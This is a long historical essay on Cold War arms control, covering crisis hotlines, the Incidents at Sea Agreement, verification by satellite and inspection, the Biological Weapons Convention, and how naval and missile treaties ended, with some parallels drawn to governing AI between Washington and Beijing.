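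The duty to report dangerous events was weak because each government decided for itself which events were dangerous enough. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which displayed a large Soviet missile attack. The false alarm reached the newspapers, and Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, and the incident became public only in the 1990s. There is no public evidence that either government warned the other during its false alarm. The duty to announce test launches was easier to keep, since the other side's radars would detect the missile anyway.

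Sending that kind of notice became the everyday work of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two foreign ministers agreed in September 1987 to create. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had earlier proposed a more ambitious arrangement in which experts from both countries would work together on crises, but the Reagan administration settled for a message centre in each capital. The American centre is in the State Department and the Soviet Union put its centre in the Defence Ministry, each with officers on duty day and night.

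The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres opened in 1988 and began by exchanging notices of missile launches. An agreement signed that May required each side to give at least 24 hours' warning of any strategic missile launch, including the launch area and the expected area of impact. The INF Treaty then added notices about inspections and destroyed missiles. Under New START the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and 2023. Most were routine, which was useful because the staff learned each other's formats, faults in the line showed up quickly, and a new message did not cause alarm merely by arriving. The arrival of a message on the leaders' hotline, by contrast, suggests a crisis.

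The centres also took on new subjects. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the First AI Crisis, Washington and Beijing Need a Habit of Talking*, argue for regular contact over the planned US-China line for AI incidents.

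### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet forces had clashed since the end of the Second World War. At first the worst clashes were in the air, as American aircraft probed Soviet radar defences. McKinney (2019), reviewing David Winkler's naval history *Incidents at Sea*, puts the dead at more than 100 airmen in the 1950s. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites an estimate of more than 200 American airmen lost between 1945 and 1960. Satellites then took over much of the spying, while the Soviet navy grew and sailed further from home. Soviet trawlers carrying listening equipment cut in close to American carriers, aircraft from both sides flew low over ships, and ships deliberately bumped each other.

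In May 1967 Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan tried to disrupt flights from the carrier *Hornet*, and on two consecutive days they collided with the destroyer *Walker*, which was keeping them away. The collisions caused only dents and bent guardrails. But *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) recounts that Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, wanted future guidance to American captains to include the possible use of weapons. The Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

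Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason Moscow accepted, though they say the evidence does not allow a precise weighting. A Soviet naval exercise in 1970 involved more than 200 vessels, which showed how many ships might be nearby when something went wrong. A Soviet interpreter said privately that the admirals worried about the judgement and ship-handling of their younger captains. Moscow also had more to lose than before, because the US Navy could now retaliate by harassing Soviet intelligence ships off the American coasts.

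In negotiating the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Soviet side wanted fixed limits on how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, while the American side wanted general standards of conduct. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that the Soviet side gave way after being promised that the two sides could return to the question, which they never settled. Warner, then secretary of the navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the leaders signed the ABM Treaty.

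The rules, as FAS summarises them, allowed the two navies to keep watching each other but restricted how they did it. Ships had to avoid collisions and stay out of the way of the other side's formations. A ship on surveillance had to keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships it was watching. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, stage other mock attacks, or shine lights at the other ship's bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Ships also had to signal what they were doing, using agreed codes for activities that other crews might misread. The code IR 1, for example, meant oceanographic work. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

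Several of these standards were vague, which Schelling's argument about sharp limits suggests would cause trouble. The agreement worked despite this because it had a consultative body, a standing forum for raising complaints and settling ambiguities. If an American captain reported a violation, the US Navy took it to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Admirals from both navies also met once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow, to review the year's incidents. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) partly credits the agreement's success to its management by naval officers, including some who might have to follow the rules at sea.

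The first review of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement took place in Washington in May 1973. The American chairman, Vice Admiral Weinel, told his delegation not to boast, not to look for secrets and to admit that the Russians might be right. When the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel told his counterpart, Admiral Alekseyev, that the Americans were still searching it. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The meeting produced a protocol that extended the agreement's ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

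### The naval channel in the crises of the 1980s

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 nearly interrupted the reviews. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, persuaded the department not to. Cifrino argued that Moscow might call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow but turned down the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

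The reviews of 1981 to 1983 were frank but cordial. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, was hostile to the Soviet fleet, but he said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, it stopped. The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the naval channel, and Admiral Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the harassment stopped. The 1984 review took place less than a year after the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in Geneva. According to another American admiral, the Soviet delegation at the review discussed its conduct openly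 and did everything it could to save the agreement.

The collision of February 1988 was different because both governments had intended a confrontation. Two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, the right of ships to cross a coastal state's waters peacefully. Two Soviet ships rammed them, causing little damage. The 1972 rules applied only on the high seas, so they did not cover the dispute. Griffiths nevertheless credits the agreement for how the dispute ended. The admirals discussed the collision frankly at their review four months later. McKinney adds that the American delegate, Vice Admiral Mustin, accepted that such voyages were needlessly provocative and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, Moscow acknowledged the right of passage, and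 Washington indicated that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right there.

### How much the agreement changed

Most accounts agree that incidents became rarer after 1972. Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success in the title of his 1985 article in *International Security*. Winkler writes that incidents dropped off substantially in the first decade, and Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The size of the drop is hard to establish. Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, but the public evidence for later years is largely the word of American officials, who had reasons to speak well of the agreement. McKinney criticizes Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, so it remains unclear whom the Soviet navy blamed for the incidents.

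Incidents could also fall without any agreement. Redden and Saunders note that they dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, after Washington had complained but before talks began, and rose again in 1970. Better political relations might explain part of the later fall, but probably not most of it, because by Lehman's account harassment did not return to its old level when relations collapsed after 1979. Soviet captains had also gained experience by then, which would have reduced incidents even without the agreement. The agreement still probably deserves a good share of the credit, mainly because particular practices stopped after complaints about them.

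The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang is more skeptical, arguing in *Beyond Competition* that each government wanted fewer incidents only in ways that suited its other strategic aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. This is a fair description but not a criticism, because the agreement was meant to keep a captain's mistake from starting a war while the rivalry went on, not to improve relations in general.

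### What the working channels had in common

The arrangements asked little of either side and gave their staff something to do in ordinary times.

| Arrangement | Who ran it | Ordinary use | What each side gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Military operators and translators, for the leaders | Hourly tests | Nothing |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | National governments, through the hotline if urgent | Notices of some missile launches | Some secrecy about accidents and launches |
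| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Naval officers | Complaints through attachés, yearly reviews | Some kinds of harassment |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Duty officers | Notices of launches and treaty business | Little beyond what the agreements already required |

Putting professionals in charge helped because they knew the work and wanted the arrangement to last. Captain Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the reviews partly because they set it apart from the other Soviet services, none of which dealt directly with an American counterpart. A country may be less careful to protect such contact if its military gains no standing from it.

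The reviews got little publicity, which made it easier to admit mistakes. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s, told the U.S. Naval Institute that a Soviet admiral admitted a pilot's violation and said the pilot would be punished. Schoette had never heard of anything like that in arms control talks.

Both sides also benefited from restraint in roughly the same way, because by 1972 each had ships that the other could ram and spies that the other could harass. The incentive would have been weaker ten years earlier, when American forces did most of the watching. Redden and Saunders made the same point in 2012 about China, where good procedures could not make up for a difference in interests. China already had rules for meetings with the US Navy, but it disliked American surveillance near its coast and accepted some risk of accidents to discourage it.

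None of these arrangements needed inspectors, because the rules applied to events that the other side could largely observe for itself. When two ships nearly collided, both crews saw it happen, and the side that complained usually had photographs or logs. Radars could confirm a missile launch. The exception was the duty to report nuclear accidents and false alarms, which also seems to have worked least well.

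### Able Archer and the limits of a channel

All of these measures except the risk reduction centres were in place in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed authorising the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials still seem to have misread the exercise. Since 1981 the Soviet intelligence services had been instructing officers abroad, under an operation called RYAN, to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, including unusual activity at government buildings late at night. During Able Archer the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

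Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. A secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. But Simon Miles's 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't* argues that Soviet commanders were following the exercise and understood what it was. The case that there was some alarm in the Soviet military is stronger than the case that leaders in Moscow expected an attack that week, which no good documentary evidence supports.

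Even the milder version shows the limits of these channels. Washington sent no reassuring message because nobody there knew that one was needed. Western governments learned of the Soviet fears largely afterwards, in part from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. A Soviet officer who suspected an attack would have had little reason to ask about it, since an attacker would also have said that it was only an exercise. Leonard Perroots, the chief of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If there was a serious danger, his caution probably did more to contain it than any of the agreements did.

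Two months before Able Archer, the two governments had used the naval channel successfully in the Sea of Japan. The Americans could see what Soviet ships were doing, object to it, and watch whether it stopped. During Able Archer, neither side could use the existing agreements to find out what the other intended. In 1989, at Jackson Hole, the two governments agreed to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving strategic bombers, and to send the notices through the risk reduction centres. That rule would still not have covered a headquarters exercise like Able Archer.

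## How did each side know whether the other was complying?

Naval officers could see when a ship broke the rules. Missile limits were harder to check because the missiles were deep inside the other country and, until the late 1980s, the Soviet Union refused to let American inspectors near them. The first agreements therefore limited only what satellites could count.

### Satellites and the promise not to hide

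In January 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with inspectors to verify compliance. Moscow refused. Officials in Washington privately had doubts too, because inspecting warheads might reveal American designs. A senior official later said that inspecting each other's arsenals had been no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians.

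Eight years later, SALT I limited some of the same weapons without inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to better satellites. The negotiators also chose to limit launchers rather than missiles, because a country can store missiles under a roof, out of the satellites' view.

Better satellites are probably only part of the explanation, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. The missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the end of the decade the missiles had their own hardened silos. The Soviet Union was also still behind in numbers in 1964, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge.

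The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement referred to these satellites and other sensors only as "national technical means". Each side could use its own to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's or to deliberately conceal weapons in ways that impeded verification. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so shipyards could keep building under a roof. No American president publicly confirmed that the United States photographed other countries from space until Carter did in October 1978.

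The promise not to interfere made blinding a satellite a violation in itself, so a government that blinded one to hide its cheating would have given the other side an early warning.

### Counting rules

Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile, so SALT II, signed in 1979, counted by missile type. Once a country had tested a type with several independently targeted warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards a limit of 1,200, whatever its missile actually carried. Each side could observe the other's flight tests with radars, ships and listening posts.

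The rule could overcount missiles with multiple warheads. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead silos, giving up some of its allowance to avoid an inspection.

SALT II also required the two sides to exchange figures for their own forces. In the SALT I talks, the Americans had supplied the numbers for both arsenals. When the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov handed over his country's figures, he reportedly said that this had repealed 400 years of Russian history. The treaty never entered into force, but later agreements kept the counting by type and the exchange of data.

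### Inspectors at the factory gate

These methods did not work for the intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty abolished. The missiles were small, and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to visit American stealth aircraft plants and radar factories. Critics in Washington called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA advised doing without on-site inspections altogether.

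Moscow, by contrast, was becoming more open to inspection. In August 1986 the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned the Politburo that inspections of conventional forces would show foreigners how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him, having concluded that much of what the military wanted to hide was embarrassing but would not help the Americans win a war. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, which was more than Washington wanted to grant in return.

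Under the treaty, each side declared the location of its missiles and launchers, and the other side's inspectors visited to check. Inspectors also watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its share of the 2,692 missiles. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. For up to 13 years, each side could keep a team living outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

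The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a nearly identical first stage. Opening every canister would have shown the Americans far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept. American engineers built an X-ray machine, CargoScan, that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, and revealed little else. The Soviet side later complained that CargoScan's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a second device, which told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

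START, signed in 1991, applied similar methods to long-range weapons and added an exchange of telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. New START, which took effect in 2011, went further on warheads by letting inspectors pick a missile at a base and count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design. Each missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

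Under New START, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices and carried out 328 inspections, which let each side check the other's notices. If a notice listed a numbered missile at a repair plant and an inspector found it at a base, the inspector would know the report was false. A side that wanted to cheat would have had to keep a large set of records consistent for years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty was later suspended and then expired.

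### The Standing Consultative Commission

Even with evidence, two countries can disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) treats resolving such disputes as a separate task from monitoring and verification. SALT I gave this task to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, both sides saw early in the talks that a permanent body would probably be useful. The commission had no judge and could not order either side to do anything.

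One early dispute concerned Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. The ABM Treaty allowed tests of missile defences only at existing ranges or ones that both sides agreed to add. In 1975 the United States saw a new missile defence radar on Kamchatka, which it had not regarded as a test range. Soviet officials replied that the range had existed when the treaty was signed and that an older radar already stood there. The United States accepted this, and in 1978 the commission wrote a rule to prevent similar disputes. The rule, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission*, required a country building a new range to notify the other within 30 days of starting construction of a launcher or radar there.

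The 1978 statement also clarified when a weapon counted as "tested in an ABM mode", after the United States complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar in missile defence tests. The State Department told the U.S. Senate in 1979 that each Soviet activity it had questioned had either stopped or had an acceptable explanation. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* disputes this, claiming that the Soviet Union kept testing air-defence missiles against targets above 100,000 feet.

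The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a much larger radar, which American satellites found under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, in 1983. The ABM Treaty restricted early-warning radars, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. New ones had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a national missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed.

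The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of a violation in January 1984. In March, Pike, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, argued that the two sides could still negotiate a solution. But Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission's role, which had been particularly active under Carter, was heavily downplayed in Reagan's first term. In 1985 Moscow offered to stop work if the United States abandoned improvements to its own radars in Greenland and Britain, but Washington refused. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records Reagan's complaint, after the Reykjavik summit, that extensive talks in the commission and elsewhere had not corrected Soviet violations.

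In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed unconditionally to dismantle the radar, and the next month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Later Soviet accounts suggest that planners had put it inland to save money, since a lawful site in the far north would have meant building on permafrost.

Verification had worked at Krasnoyarsk. The Americans found the radar before it was finished, and nobody disputed that it existed or where it stood. The two sides disagreed about its purpose. The commission could settle the Kamchatka dispute by clarifying a rule, which required little of either side, but the only real remedy at Krasnoyarsk was for Moscow to abandon an enormous project and admit that it had been wrong. Officials in Geneva could not bring about that change of policy.

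### Too little monitoring or too much

CargoScan and the covers on the warheads both addressed the transparency-security trade-off, the problem that monitoring close enough to catch cheating may also reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. They say fear of cheating cannot be the full explanation, because a country that means to comply can prove it by letting inspectors look.

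In their model, country B may try to arm in secret and country A watches. Ignoring the discount that they apply to later periods, A can deter B from cheating if:

(*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)) × *S* ≥ *qG* − *k*

Here *q* is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what B gains by arming, compared with what it would get once punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if A detects the effort or the effort succeeds, because the model assumes new weapons become visible at once.

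Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 0.2, *S* is 4, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.4. Then A needs at least a 25 percent chance of detecting the effort. If the gain from arming doubles to 20, A needs at least 87.5 percent. This minimum, or floor, rises with the gain from arming and with the speed at which B could achieve it.

There is also a ceiling. As monitoring becomes more intrusive, A learns more about B's defences, factories and weak points, and so would do better in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level A would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. B can foresee this and won't allow that much access. An agreement is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling:

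```
Agreement possible
none |------- floor ======== ceiling -------| full access
      cheating     both sides       B is too
      pays         comply           exposed

No agreement possible
none |------- ceiling ...... floor ---------| full access
```

If A's satellites and spies already gather enough information to verify B's compliance, B need not admit inspectors, and the limit on what B can safely reveal does not matter. This was the case under SALT I. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, as both sides did under the INF Treaty. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because near-perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than without a deal.

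Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods, starting with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to get Saddam overthrown. Washington took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

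Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so the powers could monitor each other well enough through spies and newspapers. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Britain resisted inspections because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

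The third set of cases pairs Cold War failures with later successes. Between the failed 1964 freeze proposal and SALT I, better satellites let each side see more of the other's weapons from outside its territory. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in 1983, but redesigned inspections had made it less risky to admit inspectors by the time of the 1987 treaty.

The Iraqi and British cases are the most persuasive, because captured tapes and cabinet papers show leaders weighing the trade-off in private. The INF case is less clear, because Soviet leaders decided inspections were fairly safe at about the time they decided they wanted an agreement, and wanting the agreement may have led them to see inspections as safe. Domestic politics may also matter more than Coe and Vaynman allow. They treat disputes between hawks and doves mostly as disagreements about how much monitoring is enough,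 but some hawks would have opposed even a perfectly verified treaty.

Monitoring deters a government only if it expects consequences when its cheating is detected. In the model, A punishes cheating that it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that Washington is usually reluctant to accuse its opponents and act on violations, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Krasnoyarsk fits this only partly, since Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union within a year and the radar never entered service, but the United States stayed in the treaty throughout the six-year dispute.

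### Civilian technology and the limits of inspection

The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. Political scientists who have compared two dozen kinds of weapon ask whether an observer can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitoring has to be closer if the uses look alike, and if the technology is widespread, inspectors who come to check one weapon will learn about many other things.

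| | Specialised technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to identify | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements checked by intelligence or restricted visits |
| Military use hard to identify | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

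Nuclear technology shows that dual use doesn't by itself rule out arms control. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear plants are few and stand apart from most other military activity, so granting that access is less dangerous.

Compliance was at first easy to check for satellites, but they became the hardest category. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans said it was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. By 1984, the Reagan administration also said that inspections might disclose American military and commercial secrets. Worsening relations after 1979 also made agreement harder, but the problem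 of telling weapons from civilian craft came first.

On this view, AI also belongs in the hardest category. Software for a weapon may look much like software for a warehouse, and inspecting either closely could reveal a company's or an army's most valuable work. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical readings that both sides' experts would accept, but no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Checks on hardware, such as chips and data centres, would be intended to avoid part of this difficulty.

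States can instead agree to limit how they use a technology while remaining free to own it. For example, an attack on a satellite is easier to observe than a satellite's hidden ability to attack. But the victim may learn of the violation only when the damage is done. These categories also depend on judgement, and the satellite case shows that a technology can change category within a decade or so.

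### The ban that nobody could check

Biotechnology is the only technology in the hardest category that states agreed to ban from military use. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

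The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, which was created in the early 1970s and posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

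In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outsiders could examine the site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and said military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. American and Russian researchers then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

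The detection lag, the time between a violation and when the other side discovers it, was therefore well over a decade for the programme as a whole. Even a fatal accident did not expose the programme. By contrast, a satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar during construction, and the difference is mostly due to how visible each activity was from outside.

Inspections might have shortened the lag, but the same trade-off applied. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons. By then the US government knew a good deal about what the Soviet Union had been hiding.

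Some bans seem to hold without verification. Lamberth and Scharre point to the ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far, and note that the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections either. A country would gain little from keeping most of these weapons secretly. A blinding laser, for example, is of little use in storage, and using one would leave evidence. The record may look better than it is, though, because undiscovered violations are counted as compliance.

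The biological case also shows that leaders may cheat because they believe the gain is large, even if it isn't. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads, and it is still unclear what its commanders thought anthrax would add. Former Soviet scientists have said that they believed the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors believed this too, the lack of inspections not only helped the Soviet Union hide its program but also left the United States unable to show that it had ended its own.

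The convention therefore suggests that a ban is likely to fail when a government values the forbidden work, can hide it among legitimate work, and expects little punishment if someone finds it. All three conditions could easily hold for a promise not to develop some dangerous AI capability in secret, but they would not all hold for a promise about conduct the other side would notice, such as answering an emergency call.

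## Why did some treaties end?

How long an arms control agreement lasts depends only partly on compliance. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for about two decades, but the convention is still in force. New START expired in February 2026 and no treaty has replaced it, even though Russia seems to have stayed close to the treaty's limit on warheads until then.

### How a treaty ends

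Arms control treaties have ended in four ways, sometimes in combination.

- Expiry: the treaty reaches an end date written into it. New START ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five.
- Withdrawal: a party uses an exit clause. The ABM and INF treaties each let a party leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.
- Suspension: a party stops carrying out its duties without leaving. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules, allows this in a few situations, such as a serious breach by the other side.
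- Breach and response: one party stops complying and the other withholds something in return, until little of the treaty still works.

When a government leaves a treaty under a clause that lets it withdraw to protect its supreme interests, its use of the clause reveals little about its motive, because no court reviews the claim. The United States used such a clause in 2001, when it was not accusing Russia of cheating, and again in 2019, when it was making that accusation.

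### The naval treaties and Japan's exit

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan could keep three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, though France and Italy did not accept all of it.

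Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits ended two years later. Japan said the unequal ratio was unfair and left it insecure, and demanded the same ceiling for everyone. When the other powers refused, it walked out of a later conference in January 1936.

The Japanese historian Sadao Asada traces the decision to a struggle inside the navy. The officers who accepted the ratio in 1922 thought Japan could not win a building race against American industry, and the navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget. Their opponents believed Japan needed at least 70 percent of the American fleet to defend itself. These opponents gained control in 1933 and 1934, when the navy minister forced leading supporters of the treaties to retire. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and announced it was leaving the League of Nations,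 so war with the United States over China looked more likely than it had in 1922.

### Did the naval treaties reward the party that left?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, treats this history as a warning about AI. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* claims that the 1922 treaty "merely reorganized the competition in a way that favored the party willing to defect". On this account, Japan began building without limits in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years designing their navies around the treaty's rules.

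After 1922 the competition moved to other warships. The powers built large cruisers, which the Washington treaty limited in size but not in number, and turned half-built battleship and battlecruiser hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan also cheated, most clearly with the Mogami-class cruisers, which weighed more than it declared and could later be fitted with bigger guns. The ban on new fortifications helped Japan in 1941, when Guam and the Philippines had weak defences. Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) argues, much as R Street does, that the treaties restrained the democracies more than they restrained Japan.

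The claim that Japan came out ahead is much weaker. The treaty still limited Japan's battleships for two years after Japan gave notice, which gave the others time to prepare. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits lapsed. The United States began one that October, and Japan began the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in November. American weakness was also due less to the treaties than to Congress, which by 1934 had still not paid for enough ships to bring the US Navy up to its permitted size.

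In *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), the historian Stephen Pelz describes how Japan's exit started a race Japan could not win. In July 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the US fleet by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated in 1941 that their navy, then about 70 percent as strong as the American one, would fall to about 30 percent by 1944. That forecast was one of Japan's reasons for going to war when it did.

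Japan's advantage from leaving therefore lasted only until American shipyards caught up. This would be less reassuring if the other side could not see the defection, or if a lead of a few months were decisive, as some people expect with AI. R Street makes a fair point here, since AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage that a rival could measure. It objects to binding limits but supports continuous dialogue and crisis channels between Washington and Beijing, and cites the Moscow hotline as a good example.

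### The ABM Treaty, 2002

On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave Russia notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Bush said it kept the United States from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states", by which he chiefly meant North Korea, Iran and Iraq. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998. A few weeks earlier, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's defence secretary, had warned that such countries could develop long-range missiles within about five years of deciding to do so.

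Neither cheating nor a quarrel with Moscow explains the withdrawal. The Krasnoyarsk dispute was long over, and relations had warmed after the September 2001 attacks. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. He and Bush signed a new treaty on warheads in May 2002.

The attacks do not explain the withdrawal either, because Bush had already promised in a campaign speech in September 1999 to leave the treaty if Russia would not amend it. Republicans in Congress had wanted a national missile defence for years, and a law passed in 1999 made it American policy to deploy one as soon as the technology allowed. Critics thought the administration could have gone on testing for some time within the treaty or an amended version of it, and that many of its officials simply objected to limits on American forces. The technology was not obviously ready, since the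 US interceptors deployed from 2004 missed in roughly half of their tests. North Korea's missiles were a serious reason to build defences, but Bush's election probably did more to determine when the United States left the treaty.

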